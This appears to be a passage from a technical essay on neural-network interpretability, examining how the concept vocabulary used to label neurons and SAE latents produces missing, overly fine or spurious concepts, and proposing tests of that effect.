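The interpretability result resembles the BERT illusion, since the inputs that activate largely random units can also be easy for a language model to describe. The entries in a vocabulary may therefore be easy to describe but have little to do with the network's features.

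These dictionaries may have learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with this limit matched the trained SAEs on interpretability, but because its directions could still move this far toward features, the match doesn't show that learned directions are unimportant.

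Shi and colleagues add that the editing test was informative at only one of the three sites examined. In a separate study, dictionaries with fixed random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit. The results are therefore stronger evidence against particular evaluation scores than against SAEs in general.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth found 43%. If language models have a similar mix of common and rare features, scoring a neuron against such a dictionary could miss most of the neuron's rare features.

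### Missing concepts

These results show three kinds of error in a vocabulary, and each needs a different remedy. The first is a missing concept, such as the dice in the opening example. A missing concept usually makes the count too low, but it can also raise the count, as with the vertical-rails neuron.

Researchers can check whether the list is missing a concept by looking for inputs that activate the neuron but that no listed concept explains. They can then add words to the list, or have a language model write labels freely, as PRISM does. Neither method helps if the missing concept never appears in the probe data.

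Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe data similar to the network's training data. To measure the similarity, they suggest retraining only the network's final layer on the probe images to imitate its original predictions, then checking how often the two sets of predictions match. For their scene network, the predictions matched 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so both datasets missed part of what the network had learned. Even a dataset that scores well can leave out rare concepts.

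*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures how much a neuron's label depends on the particular inputs in the probe data. It creates many new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, labels the neuron on each, and reports a set of candidate concepts that should include the right one with a guaranteed probability. Each new dataset omits any given input about 37% of the time, so a label that depends on one unusual photograph will often disappear.

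Resampling the dataset helps with unstable labels, but every new dataset contains only inputs from the original, so a concept missing from the original, such as dice, is missing from all of them. The result is also ambiguous for a polysemantic neuron. A set of labels containing "cat" and "car" could mean that the neuron responds to both, or that it responds to one and there isn't enough data to tell which.

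### Concepts that are too fine

A vocabulary that separates knives from forks makes the concept count too high if we only care about cutlery. The usual remedy is to merge similar labels, and the curve shows how this changes the count at every merging distance. However, these distances measure similarity of meaning according to an embedding model. The network we are studying might represent knives and forks as one concept, or as two with quite different uses.

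Researchers can group SAE latents that point the same way, but this doesn't always work. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues found that it failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B, while statistics on which latents fire together did separate them. However, latents produced by splitting often fire on different inputs, so looking only for latents that fire together could miss them.

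A causal test would be more convincing. If changing one latent affects the network's behaviour differently from changing another, there is good reason to count them separately. Shi and colleagues mention a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten latents share one simple property, the position of a name. They found no study establishing that those latents have distinct roles.

Fine vocabularies also make explanations harder for people to check. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32.

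### Concepts the network does not use

Pictures of cutlery often contain dining tables. If "dining table" is on the list, our neuron may match it well enough to be counted as detecting another concept, even though it doesn't respond to tables without cutlery. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes this problem for classifiers trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. Such a classifier can be highly accurate after learning something merely correlated with the concept, so its accuracy doesn't show that it detects the concept itself.

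In Karvonen and colleagues' study of chess-playing transformers, which Shi and colleagues also describe, classifiers scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, even on a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing about chess, but castling rights are partly predictable from the move number and the form of the game record.

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose removing concepts that are hard to learn. They found that "bathroom" was easier to predict from an image network's features than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", which makes it doubtful that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising these objects. They acknowledge that a concept that is easy to learn isn't necessarily one the network uses. Because they measured learnability using the features of an ImageNet network rather than those of the scene network they were explaining, a concept could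 fail the test even if the scene network represents it well.

A more direct method is to test the concept separately from whatever usually accompanies it. For our neuron, this means testing tables without cutlery and cutlery away from tables. That shows what the neuron responds to, and changing its activation can then show whether the network uses the response. Both experiments take time for every neuron and concept, and researchers can only test for a confusion they already suspect.

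### Tests on language model neurons

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of language model neurons discussed so far changes only the concepts while keeping the neurons and text fixed, so none directly tests the effect of the vocabulary. Fereidouni and colleagues come close. They scored the same Gemma model on several labelled datasets and found much more overlap between parts of speech than between encyclopedia topics. But the text changed along with the concepts, and they scored residual-stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons.

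An earlier study, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), considers whether the BERT illusion could affect its results on neurons that promote a particular next word. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, so the patterns are less likely to come from one kind of writing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in certain contexts, and it leaves lower activations to future work.

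It would be fairly easy to test the vocabulary's effect directly using PRISM's clusters. Researchers could keep each neuron's clusters fixed and label them from a coarse list of concepts, then from a fine list, then from the fine list with a random tenth of its concepts removed. They could then compare how much the neurons' ranking changes between lists with how much it changes when the same clusters are labelled again with the same list.
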